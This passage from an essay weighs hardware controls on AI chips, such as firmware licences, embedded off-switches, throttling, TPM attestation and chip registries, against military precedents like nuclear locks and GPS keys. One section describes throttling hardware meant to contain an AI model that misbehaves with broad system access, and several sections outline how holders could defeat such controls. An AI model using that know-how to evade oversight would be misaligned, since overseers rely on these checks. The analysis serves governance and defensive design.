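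Tamper evidence is also nearly useless for a chip that never comes back. The Pentagon cannot examine the seal on a missile in enemy hands, which is probably why its policy emphasized delay so heavily. Inspectors cannot examine smuggled chips either. Tamper evidence and inspection therefore suit a treaty with declared data centers, while export enforcement needs a chip package that takes a long time to open or destroys its keys when someone tampers with it.

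### Ten percent of an AI server

Applying GAO's 10% to AI servers gives a rough illustration of the cost, not a forecast. If a server with eight advanced AI chips costs $400,000, anti-tamper protection at 10% would add $40,000, or $5,000 per chip. For 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, it would add $500 million to a $5 billion purchase.

This estimate is probably too high, because weapons programs often spread development costs over only hundreds or thousands of units. Spread over 100,000 AI chips, the $87 million program would have cost $870 per chip, and the $12.5 million contract $125 per chip. Adding the possible recurring charge of $3,372 to the $125 gives a total of about $3,500 per chip, at 2004 prices. At these volumes, the cost of making and fitting each enclosure matters much more than the cost of designing it.

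Cooling and repair, however, make tamper-protected enclosures harder to use in data centers. Technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts, and an enclosure that erases its keys when opened would also erase them during a repair. If 5% of the 12,500 servers needed such a repair each year and the operator had to scrap them, the loss would be $250 million a year, half the original cost of protection. An authorised service center that could open the enclosure and load new keys would avoid most of this loss, but it would be an attractive target because its staff would have legitimate access to every chip.

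The holder's circumstances also differ. Allied governments usually keep American weapons on guarded bases, and they have good reason not to open them because they depend on the United States for spare parts. An AI chip may spend its whole working life in a private building controlled by the company it is supposed to report on. That company has years to find a way around the protection and perhaps thousands of identical chips to practise on. Protection that is adequate for a weapon on an ally's base may therefore fall well short for an AI chip, and stronger protection would cost more than the 10% figure.

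### Delay and short-lived chips

A fighter aircraft may serve for 30 years, while an AI chip is likely to be out of date in about five. In one respect, this makes delay more valuable for the chip, because a year's delay covers about a fifth of its service life, compared with a thirtieth of the aircraft's. The delay also covers the chip's best year, before faster models appear.

An attacker also gains less from breaking into one AI chip than from breaking into one missile. Reverse engineering a missile reveals how all missiles of that type work, which permanently ends the delay that anti-tamper protection provides, whereas a device key opens up only its own chip. If extracting a key took a week and a smuggler's laboratory could work on ten chips at a time, a batch of 1,000 would take almost two years, and the average chip would lose about a year of useful life. Few smugglers would find that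 worthwhile. But if the first few chips revealed a design flaw that made the rest quick to open, AI chips would be no better protected than missiles.

Chips also become obsolete gradually. Traders were still moving A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to the C4ADS trade records. A treaty that limited a country's total computing power would have to count such chips for as long as they ran, so their anti-tamper protections would need to keep working after the chips were no longer leading products.

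Anti-tamper protection matters against a smuggler only if the chip needs its protected parts to run. A chip that only reports its location still runs when it stops reporting, so delaying a smuggler's tampering helps only if the enclosure also protects a limit on the chip's use.

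## Hardware that works only with permission

A chip that needs regularly renewed permission to run will stop working if a smuggler keeps it off the network, unless the smuggler defeats its protection. The United States has applied the same idea to nuclear weapons and military GPS receivers. Both systems depended not only on the hardware but also on people to hold the codes and deliver them on time.

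### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right number. Sandia's *1960s*, a timeline from the weapons laboratory that developed the lock, dates it to 1960. At the time, the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, some of them loaded on allied aircraft. At one German airfield, visiting Americans reportedly found an armed aircraft ready for take-off, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac.

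On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order is the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping one deranged person;
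- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or battle;
- keeping a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available lock would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

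In later versions of the lock, entering too many wrong codes can disable the weapon, which then has to go back to the plant for reassembly. The limit defeats guessing, but a mistake can also take a weapon out of service, so the military needs spares and a secure way to transport the disabled one. The military also still needs guards, because a lock can only delay a thief while troops try to recover the weapon.

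Custody of the code mattered just as much. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would return control to its level before the lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said in 2004 that the unlock code for American land-based missiles had for years been eight zeros. The Air Force denies this, but if Blair was right, the lock provided no protection even though it worked.

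Wiesner's memo put the cost of the full program at about $23 million and projected that installation would be complete by August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority. But when two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no lock. Installation took about two more years, and in 1981 roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

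A nuclear weapon also stays locked for almost its whole life, so a late unlock code does no harm on an ordinary day. An AI chip has to stay unlocked around the clock for years, with no American custodian beside it.

### Military GPS receivers

GPS is a closer match because a military receiver needs new permissions throughout its working life. The satellites broadcast an open civilian signal and encrypted military signals, which are harder to jam or fake. In the older generation of military receivers, a protected module called SAASM (Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module) holds the keys and decrypts the signals. The US government decides which allied governments may buy the modules and receive keys. A receiver captured by an enemy loses access to the military signals when its keys expire.

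A receiver whose keys arrive late can usually fall back on the civilian signal. Its user loses protection against jamming but can still get a position, which is a much less serious failure than a chip that stops working.

GPS also has an advantage that no AI chip shares. The satellites encrypt the signal, so someone who takes a receiver apart still can't use the signal without a current key. An AI chip needs only electricity and data from outside. It could run without its licence check, so a holder who removes the check has full use of the chip.

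The military is replacing SAASM receivers with ones for a newer signal, M-code, and the change has been slow and expensive. GAO reported in 2017 that about 700 types of weapon system would need nearly a million receivers, and that a preliminary figure of $2.5 billion would cover only some of them. The first satellite able to broadcast M-code was launched in 2005, yet GAO was still reporting delays in 2024. It also warned that specialised chips in the first M-code receivers came from a production line that was due to close, so the services had to stockpile them. An AI regulator who needed to replace the cryptography in chips already in use could expect similar problems.

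### Offline licences in firmware

The quickest way to introduce offline licences, each good for a set amount of work, would be to change only the firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a design:

1. The holder sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, through a web portal or even by email.
2. The regulator signs a small file that names the chip, numbers the licence and states how much use it allows.
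3. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the number, then counts down the allowance as it works.
5. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

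The permanent record has room for few entries if it is kept by using up spare fuses on the chip, which is one secure option. Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of these fuses left. Weekly licences over five years would need 260 entries. A chip loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off, so one that restarted every day would use 260 licences in under nine months. Longer licences would solve this, but a regulator who issued monthly licences might have to wait a month for a chip to stop. Holders could also save up licences before a ban, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof of use before they issue more.

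He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary protections, including checks that block unsigned firmware and a return to older versions. But the paper reports no working version and acknowledges that the design remains open to physical attacks, which he expects to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

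Petrie argues that licensing should be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. But within weeks of launching the first limited card, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. In a licensing system, a signed release with a serious flaw would remain usable on any chip whose holder had not yet installed a later one.

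Hardware locks also have a commercial precedent. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and notes that RAND compares it to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay. Intel's customers have little reason to mount a laboratory attack to save a fee, but a smuggler with 10,000 locked AI chips has far more to gain from one.

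### 10,000 off-switches on one chip

A firmware licence depends on a few protected parts, and an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole system. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a simple piece of essential logic, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. If enough of these pieces stopped working, the chip's results would be useless.

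Each block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's holder. The authority returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

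The blocks take up little room. Most of each one is a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, and the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. The total for 10,000 blocks is at most:

*10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors*

That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The blocks also store only the authority's public key, which isn't secret, so a thief who reads out their contents gains nothing. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a covert, non-government project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. To resist a government attacking openly, he suggests mixing in blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none.

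An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but under this design they have to defeat a large share of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The design also makes the chip less reliable, because the owner needs essentially all the blocks to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in service, about 1% of chips would have at least one bad block, or 1,000 chips in a data center of 100,000. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-design methods to control the risk. Those methods may well be enough, but the blocks would have to be very reliable.

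Issuing two licences a day for every block on a million chips would also require 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can manage that, and a redesign might let one signature cover many blocks. As designed, though, the licensing key would have to be in constant use on working servers, which would make it much harder to guard than a key kept in a vault.

Petrie's paper describes a design but does not report building a chip. Small versions of the main circuits exist, but nobody has publicly shown thousands of them working inside an AI accelerator. Ansari classifies embedded off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

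### Slowing the chip down

A less drastic limit would leave the chip running, but slowly. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a different danger, an AI model that misbehaves while it has broad access to the computer it runs on. Software safeguards share that computer with the model, so the design puts the control in circuits that software can't reach.

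The design uses four controls to restrict how the chip uses its memory. Three act on the cache, the fast memory that all parts of the chip share. One shrinks it, another delays requests to it, and the third limits how often it can respond. The fourth control restricts access to the small memories beside the processing cores. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra bits of storage.

The effect depends on whether the language model is reading a prompt or writing its answer. Reading reuses a lot of data, so cutting the cache to one-eighth of its normal size reduced speed by 80%. Writing involves more waiting for memory, so an eightfold memory delay cut speed by 80%, while shrinking the cache made almost no difference. Six workloads unrelated to language models generally slowed much less, except for one that relied on the core memories.

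The controls also act quickly. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. Ma and colleagues convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed they give, it is nearer 0.06 milliseconds.

All of these performance results come from a simulated Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, running a trained model to answer prompts. Most AI licensing proposals aim to limit training, and it is not known whether the controls would slow a training run as much. A determined developer could also roughly make up for an 80% cut in speed by using five times as many chips. Under RAND's 1% fallback, the developer would need 100 times as many.

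Ma and colleagues leave open who would trigger the slowdown and how. Their chip runs at full speed until a signal arrives, so a smuggler could block an outside signal by disconnecting the chip. For export control, the chip would have to slow down when its licence expired. Combining the throttle with an expiring licence seems more attractive to me than using either alone, since a licensing mistake would slow a customer's work without stopping it.

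### What each system demands

| System | Who issues permission | How often | If permission lapses by mistake | If someone steals the key or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon lock | Military command | Only when troops may need the weapon | Weapon stays locked | Thief still needs the weapon, and commanders can change the code |
| Military GPS | US military, for its own forces and approved allies | On a regular schedule | Receiver falls back on the civilian signal | Unauthorised use until the keys change |
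| Firmware licence | Regulator | About weekly in Petrie's example | Chip stops | Unlimited forged licences on chips that still accept the old key |
| Embedded off-switches | Regulator or a group of governments | About twice a day in Petrie's estimate | Chip stops | Unlimited forged licences for every chip built with that key |
| Throttling | Not settled | Only when something triggers it | Chip keeps running at full speed | Depends on the trigger, which Ma and colleagues leave to others |

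If the private key is stolen in the firmware version of licensing, the maker can send out an update with a new public key. Honest holders would install it, but a smuggler with forged licences would not. In the embedded version, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie suggests using a separate key for each batch of chips, which would limit the damage to one batch but require the foundry to change at least one mask for each key.

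Firmware licensing also depends on the maker keeping its firmware-signing key secret. Anyone who stole that key could sign firmware that has no licence check, and would not need the regulator's key.

### Custody of the licensing key

Petrie argues that chipmakers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver the licences through their existing servers. This division seems sensible, because a regulator is unlikely to run a global online service as well as Nvidia does.

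If a single key controls licensing, a thief who copies it can bypass the limit, and destroying every copy would permanently stop all the chips once their allowances run out. Backups make loss less likely but theft easier. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence. If any three of five key holders can sign, the system survives the theft of two keys or the loss of two.

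Dividing the key between governments is harder. Suppose the United States and China each hold one key. If a licence needs both signatures, either government can stop every chip by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, neither can prevent the other from licensing chips. Adding signatories would make this choice less stark, but a majority could still switch off a minority's chips. Ansari found no prototype of such shared control and rates it speculative. Nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

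### When a licence does not arrive

If 100,000 chips renewed their licences once a day and 99.999% of renewals succeeded, about one chip a day would stop. Large data centers already cope with broken hardware, so isolated failures are manageable. An outage at the licensing service is much worse because it affects every chip at once. Petrie recommends licences that last for days and, in emergencies, delivering them by satellite link or on a physically carried storage device.

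Power cuts are a problem for the embedded design because every block restarts with an allowance of zero. A data center with 100,000 chips would need a billion new licences before it could resume normal work. Signing them at 230,000 a second would take about 72 minutes, even if the service served no other customers. A hospital or bank that rented those chips would need a backup elsewhere.

Longer licences would make outages less harmful but would slow enforcement. A chip with a week's allowance can keep working for another week after the regulator decides to stop it. That delay is probably acceptable for smuggled hardware, which would otherwise run for years, but a week-long licence is less useful in an emergency that develops over a few hours.

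Some operators keep their data centers disconnected from outside networks for security. They would have to send the blocks' random numbers out at every renewal, and could not easily prove that the numbers contained no hidden information. Petrie puts the volume at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks with a 16-byte number each would produce about 160 kilobytes per chip.

### Safety, reliability and abuse

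The safety argument for this hardware is that a regulator might someday need to stop many chips quickly, including some it can't find. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to design biological weapons. Inspectors can't visit every data center in a week, and a location report would show where the chips were but not stop them. If the chips needed licences to run, regulators could withhold renewals while they investigated.

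Because new hardware takes years to spread, a regulator can't wait for an emergency to require these mechanisms. CNAS therefore suggests that makers build them in early and that governments leave them unused until they are needed. In 1962, Wiesner similarly advised Kennedy to put an electronic lock in every future weapon so that the option of using the locks would always exist.

Opponents worry that a later government could use a dormant switch to punish a foreign rival or a domestic critic, without first having to persuade anyone to build one. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shut-off to be political, because many states would refuse to give another country that power. Careful engineering can make a forged licence unlikely, but it can't stop an authority from refusing a licence for a bad reason. Customers would need legal protection, such as published grounds for refusal and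 a quick appeal, with licences that stay valid during the appeal.

The safety case is strong enough to justify a trial of firmware licences for risky exports. The buyer would know the terms before paying, the United States can already refuse the sale, and a fallback to reduced speed would limit the harm from mistakes. Requiring off-switches in every AI chip is much harder to defend at present. It would expose law-abiding hospitals, banks and laboratories to a new kind of outage, and nobody has publicly built such a design.

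## Remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules in government computers

An offline licence in firmware works only while the chip runs that firmware, so a regulator would want regular proof that nobody had replaced the firmware. For about 20 years, US government agencies have been buying computers that can supply this kind of proof. Each contains a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip (or a protected part of the main processor) that stores keys and records what the computer loads at startup. The agencies have used the modules much less than their purchases suggest.

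### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its built-in firmware runs first and loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. In *measured boot*, each stage computes the next one's digital fingerprint, a number called a hash, before starting it. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash. The stage sends this measurement to the module, which combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

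*new value = hash (old value joined with measurement)*

Software can add measurements to the register but can't choose its value, and only a restart clears it.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Instead of computing a real hash, it joins the digits of the old register value and the new measurement, then takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. If the firmware's measurement is 31, the joined number is 0031 and the register becomes 31. A boot loader measured at 58 gives 3158, which leaves a remainder of 54. An operating system measured at 12 gives 5412, which leaves 77. Now suppose someone alters the boot loader and its measurement becomes 59.

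| Component | Approved measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered boot loader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Boot loader | 58 | 54 | 59 | 55 |
| Operating system | 12 | 77 | 12 | 80 |

The operating system is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 80 instead of 77 because each value depends on all the earlier ones. In the toy version, an attacker could hide the change by also supplying an operating system measured at 09, since 5509 again leaves a remainder of 77. Real modules typically use a hash called SHA-256, whose values can be up to 78 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

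### What the verifier checks

The National Security Agency (NSA) has written an open-source attestation tool called HIRS, short for Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up. Its documentation, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, describes a check that works roughly like this:

1. A server sends the computer a new random number.
2. The module signs that number together with its register values.
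3. The computer returns the signed values and a log of every measurement.
4. The server checks the signature and recalculates the registers from the log.
5. The server compares each entry in the log with a reference value, which is the hash of the version the manufacturer approved.

The server needs the log to identify what changed. In the toy example, a final value of 80 shows only that something is wrong, but a log of 31, 59 and 12 reproduces the 80 and points to the boot loader. If the altered computer sent the approved log instead, the server would calculate 77, which doesn't match the signed value.

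The module records the measurements it receives and does not examine software itself, so the first piece of firmware has to report accurately. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) calls the module "an observer by design" because it doesn't block anything, so another program has to read the measurements and act on them.

A computer can also use the registers without an outside verifier. Microsoft's BitLocker encrypts a computer's disk, and the module releases the key only if the registers hold the expected values. A thief who starts a stolen laptop with different software doesn't get the key. This protects the data but doesn't report the laptop's condition to headquarters.

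### From purchasing rule to guidance

The Army required Trusted Platform Modules in its PCs by July 2006 (Gerber, *Army requires security hardware for all PCs*, 2006). A year later, the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required the whole department to include a module in new servers, desktops, laptops and hand-held organizers wherever one was available. Anyone who bought a computer without a module when one was available had to justify it in writing.

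The Department of Defense required the module before it had approved BitLocker, one of the main programs that used it. The department's rules at the time barred staff from relying on BitLocker to encrypt sensitive unclassified data because the program had not yet passed the required government validation. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explained that "many future software products" would use the module, which was already standard on most new computers. Agencies did not have to add it to old ones.

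The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction that replaced the 2007 memorandum, kept the purchasing rule and again justified it by "emerging" capabilities. It limited the rule to devices for which the department's technical security guides require a module. It also required suppliers to deliver the module switched on and made NSA responsible for identifying uses for it.

NSA's 2024 guidance came out more than ten years after that assignment and 17 years after the first department-wide rule. It sorts the possible uses into three groups:

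- The security guides already require the module for protecting login credentials and, on many devices, encrypted storage, although other encryption hardware can meet the storage rule.
- NSA recommends using it to identify computers, check their parts on delivery and watch for changes in startup measurements.
- Full comparison with manufacturers' reference values and continuous monitoring depend on features that the industry has yet to supply.

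The required uses work inside the computer. Remote attestation, as AI governance proposals imagine it, falls mostly in the last group.

This is a discouraging precedent for the CNAS suggestion to build governance features into chips early and leave them unused until governments need them. The early purchase put the hardware in place cheaply, which matters because nobody can add a root of trust to a finished chip. But installing the hardware did not by itself produce the servers, reference values and trained staff. A regulator that expected to use dormant features in an emergency would have to build and rehearse the rest of the system beforehand.

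### How much verification happens

A Pentagon organization can comply with the purchasing rule without ever using the module. NSA's guidance covers an organization that has bought the devices but "has not implemented a use case". NSA writes that the department requires only the purchase, but it strongly recommends using the module as well.

No agency appears to publish how many computers' startup measurements it verifies, so the extent of government attestation is unknown. Agencies almost certainly verify some, because several commercial security products read these measurements. The simpler products check for unexpected changes, while others assess whether a computer is trustworthy.

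NSA's tool, HIRS, is much less mature than a regulator would need. Its documentation describes a prototype for testing and development that "is not intended for production". Development continues, and NSA's public code page, nsacyber, shows an update in March 2026. But in late 2024, NSA knew of no finished product that combined module identities, signed measurements and reference data into continuous monitoring. HIRS could not load manufacturers' reference values automatically or decide on its own whether to keep a computer off the network.

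NSA says it recommends most TPM uses instead of requiring them because some could reduce device availability unacceptably for some missions. A legitimate firmware update changes the TPM's registers just as a malicious one does. If the new reference value arrives a week after the update, a strict verifier will reject good computers for that week. An AI regulator who tied a chip's licence to attestation would face the same problem, and a late reference value could leave a data center idle.

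### Keeping reference values current

Manufacturers can publish reference values in a *reference integrity manifest*, a signed list of the hashes that approved firmware and software should produce. One computer may need several manifests because its firmware, operating system and add-in cards come from different companies. The manifests must also change with every update. An agency with 50 computer models, each receiving four firmware updates a year, would need 200 new sets of firmware values annually.

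Few vendors publish manifests of expected measurements, according to NSA, so administrators have to decide which measurements to trust. They can record a new computer's measurements and watch for changes, but this does not catch changes made before delivery. NSA advises agencies to ask suppliers to publish a manifest with each product revision.

Secure Boot, a separate feature that blocks untrusted software from starting, has had better support. NSA reports that Secure Boot's reference data is widely available and quickly updated, likely because a mistake in it can stop a customer's computer from starting, while a missing manifest usually causes no trouble. Chipmakers would probably maintain reference values for AI chips more carefully if customers needed those values to keep a licence.

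The number of measurements is another difficulty. *Remote Attestation Enabling Posture Assessment for Automated GRC*, a post from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, warns that desktops and servers produce a very large number of them, from firmware through to applications. A central verifier that periodically rechecked everything would have to collect the full set each time.

Remote attestation should be easier in AI data centers than in government offices, which may have dozens of laptop models with different settings. An operator with 100,000 AI chips may have only two or three chip models running a handful of firmware versions, and a regulator would need to check only the firmware behind the governance feature. One reference value could then cover tens of thousands of chips.

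### Checking a computer's parts on delivery

A manufacturer can issue a *platform certificate*, a signed list of a computer's parts, linked to the key in that computer's Trusted Platform Module. Checking the computer against this list can reveal a swapped memory module or disk drive, which a firmware hash does little to detect. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, demonstrated the method for NIST in a project with Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Seagate and NSA, among others.

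The demonstration covered computers from manufacture through use. The manufacturer creates the certificate when it builds the computer. On delivery, an administrator obtains the certificate, checks the manufacturer's signature and runs a program that scans the parts. Intel's version reads details of components including the motherboard, processor, memory, batteries, power supplies and internal drives, and compares them with the factory record. It also confirms that the module in the computer is the one named in the certificate. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping a new computer on an isolated network until it passes, and repeated similar checks on laptops in use.

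Two of the designs would suit an AI data center. Hewlett Packard Enterprise stored the certificate inside the server, so an inspector could check the machine without a network connection. Seagate's drives used their own keys to answer challenges and sign reports of their firmware. A signed response to a new challenge is much better evidence than a reported serial number, because a counterfeit can report a copied number.

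The project also ran into the shortage of reference values. Ideally, the team would have compared Seagate's firmware measurements with a list published by the company. For the demonstration, the team instead received the values directly and built them into the checking program. That is fine for three drives in a laboratory, but a regulator could not do this for every maker and firmware version.

Diamond and colleagues describe a prototype and say that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat a system. The project did not cover protection against changes to the operating system or any safeguard that a customer could not verify electronically. It is good evidence that several large manufacturers can produce compatible certificates, but it does not estimate how often a skilled attacker would get past the check.

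A platform certificate could list the identities of all eight GPUs in an AI server. An inspector in Johor could then learn that three of them were gone, even if someone had replaced them with other chips and the server still worked. Routine repairs would need *delta certificates*, which the NSA describes as records of later hardware and firmware changes, and a regulator would have to decide which repair shops could sign them.

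Acceptance testing is easier to enforce in government because the government is the buyer. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) recommends contracts under which a computer that fails the test counts as defective and goes back to the supplier. For AI servers, a regulator could require a factory-signed certificate as a condition of the export licence.

### Software attacks, stolen laptops and hostile holders

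The Pentagon's 2007 memorandum defined the Trusted Platform Module as a chip that makes stored information more secure from "external software attack and physical theft", which are reasonable threats to consider for an office laptop. Platform certificates later added protection against someone swapping parts during manufacture or shipping. In all these cases, the attacker is someone other than the computer's owner, who wants the check to succeed.

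A Pentagon administrator can also set up the module personally, create its signing key as the computer enters service, and keep the computer in a locked building. An AI regulator may face a determined opponent who holds the hardware and has a laboratory, and the module's designers did not set out to stop such an opponent.

NSA notes that the modules have weaknesses against physical access, even for government use. A module on a separate chip is more exposed to eavesdropping on its connection to the rest of the computer, though it often has stronger tamper protection and a higher certification under the FIPS standard. A module built into the processor is far less exposed to eavesdropping but may have a lower FIPS rating and other vulnerabilities. NSA recommends neither type for every mission. For disk encryption with a separate module, it advises adding a PIN. This works because a laptop's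 user wants to keep thieves out, but it would not help against a data-center operator who knew the PIN.

Academic work published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access can undermine attestation on current server platforms. Intel and AMD, which make the processors in most servers, maintain that their products are not meant to protect against such attacks. That position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where guards protect the building and the customer worries mainly about other tenants and the cloud company's software. But a regulator who relies on these products against someone hostile who holds the hardware is using them for a purpose their makers exclude.

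NSA names Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics and Infineon as common makers of separate modules, and all three are based outside the United States, in Taiwan, Switzerland and Germany. The Pentagon accepts such modules if they conform to an international standard and the purchasing organization approves them. It does not require each one to come from a trusted foundry. This suggests that a common standard and outside certification can be enough for low-risk uses, though a compromised module would matter less to the Pentagon because it also relies heavily on guarded buildings and cleared staff.

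### Attestation on Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's recent data center GPUs use the same basic method. TRT World reported that the location software relies on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions, so the quality of the method also affects location reports.

The main difference is in who supplies the evidence.

| | Government computer | Nvidia data center GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the device's identity | The module's maker and the computer's maker; the agency can add its own certificate | Nvidia |
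| Who supplies reference values | Several hardware and software makers, or the agency's own baseline | Nvidia |
| Who can run the check | The agency, with commercial or open-source tools | A customer or other verifier, through Nvidia's online service or its open-source program |
| Who usually holds the device | The agency doing the checking | An operator that the regulator may distrust |

Nvidia publishes the reference values for its GPU firmware and driver, so a verifier does not have to collect them from a dozen suppliers. The open-source program lets outsiders see how the comparison works and run it themselves. A regulator could use it to check a GPU in Malaysia, provided the operator passed on the regulator's challenge.

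But such a check only confirms that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia has approved. Much of that firmware is closed-source, so an outsider who sees a matching hash cannot tell whether the code contains a hidden function or an error in its usage counter. Nvidia also runs the certificate authority, which vouches for each device key, and can revoke a device's certificate. An American regulator could investigate Nvidia and punish false statements, but a Chinese regulator would have far less recourse.

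Reviewing the firmware would help. Nvidia could show the source code to an approved laboratory, which would build the firmware itself and confirm that its hash matched the published one. The manifest format that HIRS supports already allows countersignatures, so a regulator could sign each release it had reviewed and refuse any release it had not signed. This would delay updates, including urgent security fixes, unless the regulator could finish a review within days.

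### China's own module

China chose not to depend on the international module. In 2007, the year of the Pentagon's memorandum, its cryptography authority published a specification for a Trusted Cryptography Module, which does a similar job using Chinese encryption algorithms. China also restricted foreign encryption products, and for years some international computer makers sold machines there with the international module missing or switched off.

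The technical gap has since narrowed. Version 2.0 of the international standard supports a choice of algorithms, including Chinese ones, and Chinese companies make modules that follow it. China has also developed the Trusted Platform Control Module, which starts before the main processor and can stop the computer from loading unapproved software. It combines the measuring and blocking functions that American PCs usually divide between the Trusted Platform Module and Secure Boot.

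A government that would not trust foreign modules in its office computers is unlikely to accept an American root of trust as the only evidence of compliance with an AI treaty. Adding Chinese cryptographic algorithms to Nvidia's chips would address doubts about the mathematics, but Nvidia would still control the device keys and the firmware.

A more promising arrangement would put two modules in each AI server, one approved by each government. Both would record the same startup measurements, and each would sign them with a key that the other government could not obtain from its own suppliers. This would protect each side against forged signatures from the other's module. Both modules would still receive their measurements from the server's and GPUs' firmware, so the governments would have to agree on who could inspect that first piece of code.

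## Accounting for cryptographic equipment and a registry of AI chips

A server can sign reports only while someone keeps it switched on and connected, but a ledger can also cover chips in crates, on shelves and in repair shops. The United States has long kept such records for its encryption equipment, including controlled cryptographic items, which are unclassified but sensitive enough that the government tracks each one. Several AI governance proposals call for similar records of AI chips.

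### Accounts, managers and codes

Department of Defense policy requires an inventory of communications security equipment, including controlled cryptographic items. The records are central, but each item belongs to an account, a local administrative unit that holds equipment and is responsible for it. The Navy's rules are in the Naval Communications Security Material System's manual, *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010, amended through 2015). Every account has a six-digit number. Its commanding officer appoints in writing a manager and alternates who share the responsibility. The manager must belong to the US military or civil service.

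A *central office of record* keeps the master list of what the accounts hold. The US government has 22 of these offices, seven of them in the Department of Defense, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024).

An accounting code sets how closely anyone follows an item.

| Code | Type of material | Who keeps track | How |
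|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office, from production to destruction | By serial number |
| 2 | Physical | Central office, from production to destruction | By quantity |
| 4 | Physical | The account, after it reports receipt | By quantity |
| 6 | Electronic keys | Central office, from production to destruction | By electronic record |
| 7 | Electronic keys | The facility that generated them | By electronic record |

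The code does not depend on how secret the item is. An unclassified device can have code 1, which is the closest match for an AI chip.

### One device from factory to destruction

For example, an encryption unit with code 1 and serial number 1207 leaves the factory for a Navy account in packaging that would show tampering. The label gives the job title of the person who should accept the unit, never a name, so that a change of staff doesn't leave it with the wrong person. Within 24 hours of shipping the unit, the sender tells the recipient what was shipped and how.

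If the unit hasn't arrived five working days after the expected date, the recipient contacts the sender, who starts a trace. If the trace fails, the Navy assumes the unit is lost, and the account must report it. Lost shipments and shipments that show signs of tampering are reported to NSA as incidents.

When unit 1207 arrives, the manager signs for it, and the central office moves it from the sending account's list to the receiving account's. The manager can then issue it to the radio room against a local receipt. The central office doesn't need to know about this, because the unit is still charged to the same account.

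The staff of each account take inventory twice a year. Central auditors also check the accounts. An Army training text, *COMSEC Account Audits*, describes them arriving, sometimes without warning, and physically counting everything charged to an account, including items on loan to others.

At the end of the unit's life, the account needs authorization to destroy it and normally has 90 days to do so. The unit stays on the inventory until the account reports its destruction, and missing the deadline without a waiver is a reportable incident.

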